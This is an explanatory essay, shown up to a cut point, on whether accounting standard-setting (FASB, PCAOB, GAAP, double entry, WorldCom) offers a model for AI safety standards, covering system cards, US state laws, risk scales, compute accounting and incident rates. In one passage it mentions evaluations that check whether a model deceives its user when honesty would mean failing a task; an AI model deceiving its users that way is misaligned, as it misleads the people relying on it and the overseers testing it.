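# Where the comparison between accounting standard-setting and AI safety standards breaks down

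## What do accounting standard-setters do, and who wants the same for AI safety?

Accounting standards are the rules a company follows when it reports on its own finances. They cover which items to include, how to measure them and how to present them, so that an outside investor can compare the company's accounts with a competitor's. In the United States, the standard-setter, or the body that writes these rules, is a private non-profit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). A library guide from the University of Michigan-Flint dates it to 1973. Its rules are called generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP.

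AI safety has no such rulebook. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety information mostly in system cards. A system card is released with a new model and describes what the developer tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. Much of the content comes from AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One evaluation might check whether a model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, and another whether it deceives its user when being honest would mean failing its task. Each developer mostly chooses its own evaluations and reports them in its own way. Since at least 2023, people dissatisfied with this approach have pointed to accounting as an example to follow.

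### How one sale reaches an annual report

Suppose a software company listed on a US stock exchange sells a customer three years' access to its online service on October 1 for $36 million, paid upfront. The company's financial year ends on December 31. How much revenue from this sale belongs in that year's annual report?

Under FASB's revenue standard, the company reports $3 million of revenue, though management might prefer to report $36 million because the cash is in the bank. The company earns the money as it provides the service, and by the end of December it has provided three months out of thirty-six. The other $33 million goes on the balance sheet as a liability, because the company still owes the customer that much service. If it had sold software that the customer installs and runs on its own machines, it would generally have reported the licence revenue in the first year, making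 that year's figure twelve times as large.

FASB writes the rule but never sees the contract. The company, which accountants call the preparer, applies the rule, and its managers certify the result. An independent accounting firm then audits the accounts by reading the contract, confirming the payment and testing the company's procedures for recording sales. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, describes such audits as reviews of management's certified claims, covering both the numbers and the internal controls behind them. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of errors big enough to matter to a reader, a test known as materiality, but does not promise that every figure is exact.

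Auditors also need oversight, so Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for how they audit, inspects their work and disciplines them. One of its inspectors could pull the file on the software company and ask how the auditor satisfied itself about the $3 million.

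The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees all of them. It is the federal agency that requires public companies to file these reports, and it can take action against a company that files a false one. The SEC also approves the PCAOB's rules and budget, and it recognises FASB's standards as "generally accepted", which gives them legal force. For FASB's first three decades, its role rested on the SEC's authority alone. Sarbanes-Oxley then acknowledged the arrangement in statute, which the SEC Historical Society calls a watershed, and the SEC reaffirmed FASB's role in April 2003. NTIA notes that the SEC made clear at the time that it kept the power to set accounting standards itself.

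### What a standard settles

In the example, the revenue rule specifies what the company must report, when to report it (as it provides the service), how to measure it (the agreed price, spread over the term) and in what format (a line in the income statement, a liability on the balance sheet and explanatory notes). If a standard left any of these open, two companies with identical contracts could publish different numbers.

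FASB cannot foresee every transaction, so it also keeps a conceptual framework, which describes good financial information, to guide its own rule-writing. FASB's *Statement of Financial Accounting Concepts No. 8* (2018) treats two qualities as fundamental, relevance and faithful representation. Information is relevant if it could make a difference to a reader's decision, and materiality is an aspect of relevance. Information is a faithful representation if it depicts what it is meant to depict, which means it should be complete, neutral and free from error as far as possible. Four other qualities make such information more useful: comparability, verifiability, timeliness and understandability. Comparability lets a reader see how one company resembles or differs from another, or from itself a year earlier. Verifiability means that knowledgeable, independent observers could broadly agree that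 the depiction is faithful.

These aims often conflict. The current value of a half-empty office block is probably more informative to an investor than the price the company paid for it in 1994, but the old price is far easier to verify. Much of the debate in accounting is about trade-offs like this.

None of the qualities on the list is about money, though, so a safety report could be written to have all of them. That is a good part of why accounting appeals to people who work on AI policy.

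### Three regulators that AI proposals run together

"Do for AI what we did for finance" can mean at least three things, because people tend to cite three bodies as models. The third, after FASB and the PCAOB, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that supervises US brokerage firms under the SEC's oversight. FINRA writes rules of conduct for brokers, not accounting standards, and it examines the firms and fines those that break the rules.

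| Body | Whom its rules bind | Does it check compliance? | What an AI version would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Companies that publish accounts | No | Decide what a system card must contain and how to measure it |
| PCAOB | Auditors of public companies | Yes, by inspecting audits | Register and inspect the people who check system cards |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms and their staff | Yes, by examining firms | Supervise AI developers directly |

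The choice between them matters because they need different things before they can start work. A FINRA for AI could begin with rules of conduct, such as how to guard a model against theft or how quickly to report an accident, before anyone agrees on how to measure a model's dangers. A PCAOB for AI could begin by barring auditors with conflicts of interest. A FASB for AI would be harder to start because most of its job is deciding how to measure things. The newest plans, including the proposal from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, need to be sorted into the same three types.

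### The analogy in AI policy

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly made an early call for "Generally Accepted AI Principles". He wanted an independent body to write them, regulators to enforce them as the SEC does accounting standards, and auditors to check what companies disclosed. He thought existing AI principles were too vague. Dozens of organisations had published principles that required companies to avoid unfair bias, but didn't specify what to do if a system turned out to be less accurate for some skin colours than for others. He compared this to an imagined accounting rule that only required companies to report their true financial condition, which any company could claim to do.

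The more contestable half of O'Reilly's argument is that AI rules should start with the methods developers already use to manage their models, such as training on people's ratings of answers, attacking their own systems to find weaknesses ("red teaming"), filtering outputs and collecting data on use. He pointed out that medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to keep track of their own ventures, and that GAAP later codified what businesses already did. Under his proposal, AI companies would agree on a set of operating metrics and disclose them regularly, and regulators would make the best practices compulsory as they emerged. He argued that regulators who lacked that operational detail would come up with plausible but impractical ideas.

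This argument has merit, because a company that already uses a number to run its business has a reason to get it right. But a merchant who miscounted his stock lost his own money, whereas much of the harm that worries AI safety researchers would fall on outsiders, and the numbers a developer finds useful for improving a product may not capture that harm. O'Reilly partly conceded this. He cited the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had noted that harms to society at large call for broader measurement than companies usually carry out, and he allowed that irreversible steps might need outside rules before industry practice has developed them. Those exceptions cover much of what legislators now mean by catastrophic risk.

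O'Reilly went on to co-direct the AI Disclosures Project, a research effort devoted to the idea. Its *One Year Later* (2025) reprints his longer history of GAAP. After the crash of 1929, an accountants' institute proposed the phrase "generally accepted accounting principles" and standardised existing practice. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies to report, but left the details to the accountants, who worked on them through a series of organisations until FASB took over in 1973. O'Reilly thought it was still too early to write such standards for AI. According to a new foreword, the team struggled in its first year to find a standard language for so young a technology and "didn't get very far initially". It then turned to the logs and monitoring data that software companies already keep, and to building disclosure into technical protocols. One project's trouble is weak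 evidence, but it concerned the language of measurement, which FASB supplies in accounting.

The federal government considered the analogy in March 2024, in the report that contains NTIA's account of financial auditing. In response to NTIA's request for public comments, the accounting firm PwC, which has an obvious interest in new kinds of audit, recommended financial reporting to policymakers as the "gold standard". NTIA was more measured, judging the system relatively effective while acknowledging its critics. It collected ideas worth borrowing: audit oversight boards modeled on the PCAOB, yearly assessments of a company's controls over AI risk with an auditor's attestation, disclosure of each audit's terms and methods, and a federal regulator with authority across sectors. The report is now mainly of historical interest, since the states wrote the laws that followed. Every item on its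 list concerns who checks whom, and none would settle what a safety figure should measure.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued that fixed standards for AI audits are actively harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date while giving an impression of rigour. They proposed a permanent board to develop and revise audit methods as the technology changes, and wanted audits to cover a developer's whole process and safety culture as well as the finished model. They cited FASB as a precedent, along with bodies that oversee medicines and nuclear power. Yet their board would write rules for auditors, which in American accounting is the job of the PCAOB, not FASB. This confusion is common, and it matters because a method for checking a claim is much less useful if nobody has fixed what the claim must contain.

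*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by a large group from research institutes, universities and AI testing organisations, is the fullest recent treatment. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. It also grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each can support. It says financial auditing offers "perhaps the richest set of analogies", because it shows that outsiders can examine highly sensitive records without leaking them, that standard metrics allow comparison across organisations, and that checking specific claims works best when auditors also examine internal controls. In this analogy, the system card roughly corresponds to the financial statements,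 since each is the preparer's own account, which the auditor tests.

They acknowledge the model's limits. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed despite their audits, and the public still expects an audit to rule out fraud, though auditors promise much less. For AI they want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors". They also say that audits need a meaningful set of safety standards to audit against, and their survey of practice at the end of 2025 suggests that such standards were still far off. System cards differed widely in how they described outside testing, often left out the methods and sometimes did not name the testers, so it would be hard to compare them the way accountants compare financial statements.

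### What three states require

California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report, or a system card with the same content, that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same structure almost clause for clause and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Governor Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025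 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. Under the bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duties to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish a framework both begin on January 1, 2028.

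These statutes set numerical thresholds for who must report and what counts as a catastrophe. In New York and Illinois the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But they don't specify how to measure how close a given model comes to causing a catastrophe. All three laws instead ask the company to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The developer chooses which tests to run, how hard its testers push to bring out the model's full ability, what score should raise the alarm and when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. Two developers could test for the same danger in different ways, against different thresholds,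 and both comply. This is like requiring the software company to publish a revenue figure along with a note on what it means by revenue. New York's legislators declared "standardized, and objective disclosures" necessary, but they standardised only the headings of those disclosures.

That was a deliberate choice, at least in California, and a defensible one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while delay leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. Congress did something similar in 1933 and 1934 when it ordered disclosure and left the details to accountants. Unlike AI companies, though, the accountants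 had centuries of common practice to draw on.

Illinois's audit requirement has the same gap. The auditor must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to existing written standards, but Brundage and colleagues found that standards in frontier AI were still "nascent" and that most evaluations took place under one-off confidential contracts. The auditor also mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following the developer's own framework, so an honest auditor could approve a company that fully followed a weak one.

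Lawmakers are meanwhile working on enforcement and auditor oversight, the jobs of the SEC and the PCAOB in accounting, but none of their measures creates a standard-setter like the FASB. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit was announced on November 17, 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from an advocacy group that worked on several of the bills, lists two further California measures, one to develop standards for AI auditors and another to set up a state register of them, and a Virginia law that orders a study of licensing. In Congress, a bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bring in licensed organisations to assess the largest developers' frameworks.

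So an analogy with accounting can hold for institutions but fail for measurement, and each feature of accounting needs to be tested for both. The institutional test is whether a legislature or an industry could set up a body with the same powers and independence. The measurement test is whether two competent people applying the same rule to the same model would get about the same answer, as two accountants reading the software company's contract would both get $3 million.

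## Does AI safety have a common unit, as accounting has money?

Two accountants reading the software company's contract can agree on $3 million partly because the contract already states a price. This relies on a convention called the monetary unit assumption, under which accountants record only what they can express in money and treat the currency as a stable measure. Lumen Learning's *Monetary and Cost Considerations*, a teaching text, gives the hiring of a new chief executive as an example of an event they don't record. They may mention the appointment in the notes to the accounts, but they make no entry for it in the books, even though it may matter more to the company's future than any sale that year.

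Leaving such things out lets accountants do arithmetic on everything they keep in. Suppose the software company owns $4 million of servers, has $40 million in the bank and owes its customer $33 million of future service. These are different kinds of things, but because all three are measured in dollars, an accountant can add 4 to 40, subtract 33 and report net assets of $11 million. An investor can compare that figure with last year's, or with a bakery's. This works because buyers and sellers have already agreed on prices, which determine how many servers are worth a month of online access.

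AI safety would need a common unit like money before anyone could say that a developer's total risk fell last year, or that one company's models are twice as dangerous as another's.

### What arithmetic a score allows

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into four kinds of scale, according to what the numbers mean. The IFRS Foundation published a 2007 paper on accounting measurement that discussed all four. The paper was for the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for most countries outside the United States.

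| Scale | What a number tells you | Arithmetic that makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which category a thing belongs to | Counting the cases in each category | Cyberattack, fraud, biological attack |
| Ordinal | Which of two things ranks higher | Ranking, finding the middle case | Mild, moderate, severe |
| Interval | How far apart two things are | Comparing differences, averaging | Degrees Celsius |
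| Ratio | How many times larger one thing is | All of these, plus totals and ratios | Dollars, kilograms, deaths |

A ratio scale differs from an interval scale in that its zero means "none". Money is on a ratio scale, so twenty dollars is twice ten dollars. Celsius is an interval scale whose zero is the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, and the ratio changes in Fahrenheit, where the same two days are 68 and 50 degrees. Even on ratio scales, unlike quantities such as three kilograms and two metres can't be added unless someone supplies an exchange rate between them.

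The 2007 paper also pointed out that nobody can measure a whole object, only an aspect of it, such as a building's purchase cost, selling price or floor area. Likewise, the question "how dangerous is this model?" has no numerical answer until someone picks an aspect to measure.

Suppose model A scores 60 out of 100 on a test of cyberattack skills and 20 on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, while model B scores 40 and 35. If both tests count equally, A averages 40 and B averages 37.5, so A looks riskier. If the biological test counts double, because a pandemic could kill more people than a hacked power grid, A's average drops to 33.3 and B's to 36.7, so B looks riskier. The ranking flips once the biological test carries more than about 1.33 times the weight of the cyber test, and neither test shows whether the right weight is above or below that.

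Sticking to equal weights doesn't help much. If the scores are ordinal, so that 60 means only "better than 40", then any rescaling that keeps the order on each test is as good as the original. Taking the square root of every score keeps A ahead on cyber and B ahead on biology, but the equal-weight totals become 12.22 for A and 12.24 for B, so the ranking flips again.

Accountants can combine different kinds of items into one total because prices determine how much each item counts. In AI safety, somebody has to choose how much each measurement counts, and a developer that chooses its own weights can pick ones that make its model look safer.

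### Measuring what goes in and what comes out

Many people want a common measure of AI safety. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, published the same day, Osborne and Barez (2026) argued that better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, starting with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks. Those definitions should come first, because people can't use a common unit until they agree on what it should measure.

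Most existing candidates for a common unit measure capability, meaning what a model can do. Risk, the chance of harm combined with its severity, also depends on factors such as what the model tends to do, what safeguards surround it, who can use it and how well defended the likely targets are. If one company offers a model through a monitored online service and another lets anyone download an identical model, the two have the same capability but very different risks.

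Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, looks the most like an accounting quantity. It is measured on a ratio scale, where zero means none, and operations from separate training runs can be added together. The governance researchers Heim and Koessler favoured it because it correlates with capability and risk, is available early in a model's life, and can be verified by outsiders. The state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

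Even so, the count depends on rules about what to include, much as revenue does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that put the direct cost of developing its V3 model at under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3. The paper's first principle would require developers to count everything they spent on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and versions they later abandoned. The paper criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would let developers leave much of this out.

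Their other six principles would look familiar to any accountant:

- Developers need not count free, openly available resources that others made. Regulators may want an exception for anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count it as free.
- Developers may leave out work they do only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't penalise safety testing.
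- Where exact figures are unavailable, reasonable estimates are acceptable, as they are for "fair value" in financial accounts.
- Each developer must file an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
- Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, because a developer can trade one for the other. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, and human-written data is the reverse.
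- Regulators should update the rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

A standard-setter could write workable rules for measuring compute and cost, and two competent people applying them would probably get similar answers. But those answers would measure inputs to a model rather than its safety. A developer that removes pathogen research from its training data may use as much compute as before and end up with a model that is far less useful to a bioterrorist. Casper and colleagues describe compute and cost as proxies, and they quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that statistical relationships break down once policy relies on them.

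METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures performance instead. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is expressed in familiar units, minutes or hours, and for leading models it has been doubling every few months.

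A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. A model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as skilled as one with a two-hour horizon, let alone twice as dangerous. Horizons also can't be added like bank balances, since two models with two-hour horizons don't make one with a four-hour horizon. The 50% threshold is a choice, and requiring 90% success gives a much shorter horizon. Most importantly, a horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about a model's ability to work with pathogens, and no evidence about whether it would agree to help with an attack.

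The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model. This improves on averaging scores by hand because it can compare two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and no committee has to decide how much each benchmark should count.

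Epoch's index is an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is therefore 15% higher, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, it would have been 67% higher for the same two models. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. The weighting reflects how scores on different benchmarks move together, not how much damage each skill could do, so the index can't be used to decide whether biology should count double for models A and B. A model can also gain points by getting better at mathematics while its safeguards get worse.

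### Sorting models into hazard levels

Many developers use levels instead of a number, and each higher level requires stricter safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies. One element it analyses is the capability threshold, the point at which an ability would pose a severe risk and call for new protections.

Anthropic's first policy, for example, put narrow systems such as chess programs at level 1 and the general-purpose models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models with certain dangerous abilities, such as substantially raising the risk of a biological or nuclear attack. The company left the details of level 4 and above for later, and has since revised the policy. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analysed the first version as an attempt to measure catastrophic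 risk, which nobody can observe directly. In this analysis, the evidence is test results and the conditions of use, and the level is an ordinal stand-in for the risk.

Ordinal risk levels used in place of a common unit rank a level 3 model as more dangerous than a level 2 model, but don't specify how much more dangerous. They also provide no way to combine the risks of several models. Kasirzadeh noted that several models, each below the threshold for catastrophe, might exceed it together, for example if an attacker used one for each stage of a plan. A company can't check for this by adding up its models' levels, because two level 2 models aren't equivalent to one level 4 model.

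As long as each company defines its own levels, outsiders can't compare them either. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US policy proposal from November that the Washington Sun hosts on its website, lists this problem first, as "No common measuring stick". It argues that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with matching safeguards, while a handful of AI developers write their own rules with almost no oversight. Without common standards, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them and courts struggle to decide who is liable.

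The proposal would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They would test the levels against real incidents and set required safeguards for each one. The proposal cites as precedents the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

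Of those precedents, the nuclear categories have a common unit, the radiation dose that a release could cause. The Energy Department sorts a facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds. If there are several materials, it can express each as a fraction of that material's threshold and add the fractions, because the thresholds are all based on that dose. Biosafety levels rest on expert judgement about how a microbe spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists, and these factors have no common unit in which to add them.

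AI hazard levels would be like biosafety levels, at least for now, but they could still be useful. Laboratories have worked with biosafety levels for decades, and a rule that every level 3 model needs level 3 security requires only a ranking. The government doesn't need a common unit to set a minimum standard for each danger. But it can't use levels to work out whether a developer's total risk went up this year, or whether a safer biology score makes up for a worse cyber score, which are the sort of questions financial accounts exist to answer.

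### Counting incidents

Another approach is to count the harm models have done, rather than consider what they might do. Incident counts have a true zero, and incidents of similar kind and severity can be added together. But Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, explains why a count alone is close to useless. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or twice as many people may be using AI. To tell these apart, an analyst needs a rate, which is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm.

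Regulators know how many times self-driving cars have crashed and how many miles they have driven, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies and between years. For deepfakes, nobody knows how many synthetic images and videos people generate, and it isn't obvious whether the denominator should be the files, the people who see them or the occasions on which one could do damage. In hiring, Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to disclose it and vendors don't report it.

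In medicine, the injury rate for an AI system depends heavily on the unit chosen. Suppose a hospital records 12 injuries in a year in cases where an AI system played some part. If the system was active during 4,000 patient stays, the rate is 3 injuries per 1,000 stays. If clinicians responded to 30,000 of its recommendations, the rate is 0.4 per 1,000 decisions. If it produced 1.2 million outputs, most of which nobody looked at, the rate is 0.01 per 1,000 outputs. The vendor would probably advertise the last figure because it is the lowest. Santoro thinks hospitals could measure the rate per decision if they improved their records, but adds that even an accurate rate wouldn't show that the AI caused the injuries. To show that, researchers would have to compare these patients with similar patients whose doctors worked without the system.

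The new state laws have the same weakness. They make frontier developers report critical safety incidents, but they don't create a measure of use to divide the incident count by. Developers may well have one already. The AI Disclosures Project concluded that regulators and outside auditors could build on the internal dashboards that software companies already run. Developers could count conversations, hours of work by AI agents and requests blocked by safeguards, and a standard-setter could define each measure. For frequent harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, this looks like the most promising route to a common unit.

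A failure rate won't work as a common unit for catastrophes, because the number of catastrophes is zero or too close to zero for the rate to be informative. If something has gone right 300 times in a row, and each occasion carried the same independent risk, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below about 1 in 100. That is little reassurance about an event that could kill thousands of people. The risk also changes over time, since next year's models will have abilities that this year's lack.

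### Pricing the harm in money

AI safety could use money itself as its unit. An insurer multiplies the chance of a loss by its size to get an expected cost in dollars. Suppose model A brings a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion cyberattack, and model B a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of a $5 trillion pandemic. The expected cost is $20 million a year for A and $50 million for B, so B is riskier. Expected cost is the only candidate that measures risk itself, on a ratio scale, in a unit that lets people add cyber and biological dangers together.

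The answer depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in a million, B's expected cost falls to $5 million and A is riskier. Car insurers can price a policy because they have records of many crashes. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, and insurers are wary even of more ordinary AI claims. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to these claims. They may have several reasons, but insurers confident that they could price the risk would more likely be selling cover for it.

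An insurer's price also measures the insurer's own losses, which may be much smaller than society's. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer counts a $5 trillion pandemic as a $1 billion loss.

Any total in dollars would need a price on deaths. The catastrophe thresholds in the New York and Illinois laws, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, imply $20 million per casualty if the two limits are meant to be equally bad. Anthropic's first policy referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies roughly $100 million per death. Presumably none of the drafters meant to set a price, but a fivefold difference could easily reverse a ranking. Kasirzadeh objected that such thresholds lack a rigorous justification and that whoever sets them gains power over how society values human life. A developer could also argue for a higher threshold just to get its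 model into a lower level.

Trying to estimate expected harm in dollars is still worthwhile, if only because people have to write down their probabilities to do it, though for now those probabilities are guesses.

### Money is less uniform than it looks

A defender of AI safety scores could fairly reply that accountants also use a pretty bad unit. MaRS's *Stable dollar assumption*, a guide for Canadian start-ups, compares the currency in a set of accounts to a centimetre, which is useful only if its length stays the same, but the dollar's value changes. Suppose an American company bought land for $1 million in 1970 and sold it for $2 million in 1980. Its books would show a gain of $1 million. But the company would have lost purchasing power, because consumer prices slightly more than doubled over the decade and it would have needed about $2.1 million to break even.

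FASB tried to fix this with Statement No. 33, which *Price-Change Reporting* describes as an experiment. From 1979, it required certain companies to publish two extra sets of figures alongside their normal accounts. One restated the accounts in dollars of constant purchasing power. The other used current cost, meaning what the company would have to pay now for the things it owned. The two can differ a lot, because the price of a particular machine may fall while prices in general rise. In 1986 FASB made the extra figures voluntary, and American accountants went back to a unit they knew changed in value. By then inflation had dropped from over 11% to about 2%, and few readers had made much use of the figures.

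Accounts also mix different kinds of price. The measurement chapter of FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2024) accepts two systems, one based on entry prices (what it costs to acquire something) and the other on exit prices (what it would sell for). According to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB issues new chapter of Conceptual Framework*, FASB regards both as relevant and faithful. A balance sheet can therefore add an office block at its 1994 cost, less depreciation, to a portfolio of shares at yesterday's closing price. The total is in dollars, but it is neither what the company paid for its assets nor what it could sell them for.

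A balance sheet's total leaves out some of the most valuable assets. A company that builds a famous brand through decades of advertising generally reports no asset for it, while a company that buys the same brand reports what it paid. Two companies with equally valuable brands can therefore follow the same rules and publish very different balance sheets.

An AI safety unit doesn't have to be perfect. Accounting is useful even though the dollar's value changes over time and balance sheets leave out brands that companies build themselves. A rough index of AI risk might be useful too, and a standard-setter that waits for a flawless index will never have one.

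But money's faults as a unit are less serious than those of a risk score. Anyone with a table of consumer prices can correct the land sale for inflation, but no such table converts points on a cyber test into points on a biological one. Disagreements about accounting methods also tend to be about timing. The software company will report $3 million of revenue from its sale in the first year, then $12 million, $12 million and $9 million. Under a different rule it might have reported all $36 million at once, but the total would be the same because the customer paid $36 million in cash. That cash limits how wrong the accounts can be. Nothing comparable will ever establish how much risk model A's 60 on the cyber test represented. If the model never takes part in an attack, the score may have been too high, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried to use it for one.

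## What do double-entry books check, and could AI disclosures be checked that way?

Cash eventually limits how wrong a company's accounts can be, but a bookkeeper can find many mistakes much sooner by using double entry, which records every transaction twice. Merchants in medieval Italy developed the method, and accountants still use it. If AI disclosures had a similar check, readers could spot some false ones without seeing the model.

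### One purchase, written down twice

Double entry rests on the accounting equation:

**assets = liabilities + equity**

Assets are what a company owns, liabilities are what it owes, and equity is what would be left for the owners after it paid its debts. The software company's equity is its $11 million of net assets, so its equation in millions of dollars is 44 = 33 + 11. The equation always holds because accountants define equity as assets minus liabilities.

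Suppose that on January 2 the company buys another $2 million of servers and agrees to pay the supplier in March. The bookkeeper first records the purchase in the journal, a list of transactions in date order, as a $2 million debit for the servers and a $2 million credit for the debt. Debit and credit are the names of the left and right columns. A debit increases an asset or an expense, and a credit increases a liability, equity or revenue.

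The bookkeeper then copies both amounts into the ledger, which has a page for each account. The servers page rises from $4 million to $6 million, and the supplier's page rises from zero to $2 million. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper lists the balance of every account in a trial balance. If nothing else has happened, it looks like this:

| Account | Debit ($ million) | Credit ($ million) |
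|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | |
| Servers | 6 | |
| Service owed to customer | | 33 |
| Owed to server supplier | | 2 |
| Equity | | 11 |
| **Total** | **46** | **46** |

If the totals differ, somebody has made a mistake, and the size of the gap can help locate it. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Prepare a Trial Balance* recommends dividing the gap by two and by nine. A $100 balance in the wrong column makes one total $100 too high and the other $100 too low, so the gap is $200, twice the misplaced amount. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. If a bookkeeper types $3,500 of equipment as $5,300, the gap is $1,800, or nine times $200.

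Many other mistakes leave the totals equal. Here is what would happen to the software company's trial balance after six different errors:

| What the bookkeeper does | Debits ($ million) | Credits ($ million) | Do the totals reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the servers but forgets the debt | 46 | 44 | Yes |
| Types $20 million for the servers and $2 million for the debt | 64 | 46 | Yes |
| Types $20 million for both | 64 | 64 | No |
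| Leaves out the purchase | 44 | 44 | No |
| Records the purchase as repairs, an expense | 46 | 46 | No |
| Adds a $10 million sale to a customer who doesn't exist | 56 | 56 | No |

Most accounting software rejects an entry if its debits and credits are unequal, so errors that would make the totals differ have become rare. Other errors are still possible, including those a dishonest manager would want to make.

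### WorldCom and Wirecard

The American telephone company WorldCom committed one of the largest accounting frauds in history by putting real payments in the wrong account. It paid other carriers for access to their networks, and GAAP required it to report these fees, called line costs, as expenses. In a complaint against WorldCom's controller, David Myers, the SEC alleged that he and other managers moved about $3.8 billion of line costs into asset accounts over five quarters, starting in early 2001. For the second quarter of 2001, they debited assets by $560 million and credited line costs by the same amount. WorldCom then reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million for a quarter in which it had lost $401 million.

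The cash had left the company, so even its bank statements would have agreed with its books. But the SEC alleged that no documents supported the transfers, so an auditor who asked for the paperwork behind the new assets could have uncovered the fraud. Myers and others signed letters assuring the auditor, Arthur Andersen, that the accounts followed GAAP and that it had received all the records. According to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History*, an internal audit found the problem in 2002, and Andersen complained that the finance chief had never told it about the transfers.

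The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, defended the entries in a memo, according to a press report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*. He argued that the company was paying for spare capacity it would need later, and that the fees were therefore a cost of winning customers. Accounting rules sometimes let companies treat such costs as assets, so anyone who found the entries could not be sure they were wrong without also knowing the rule on line costs.

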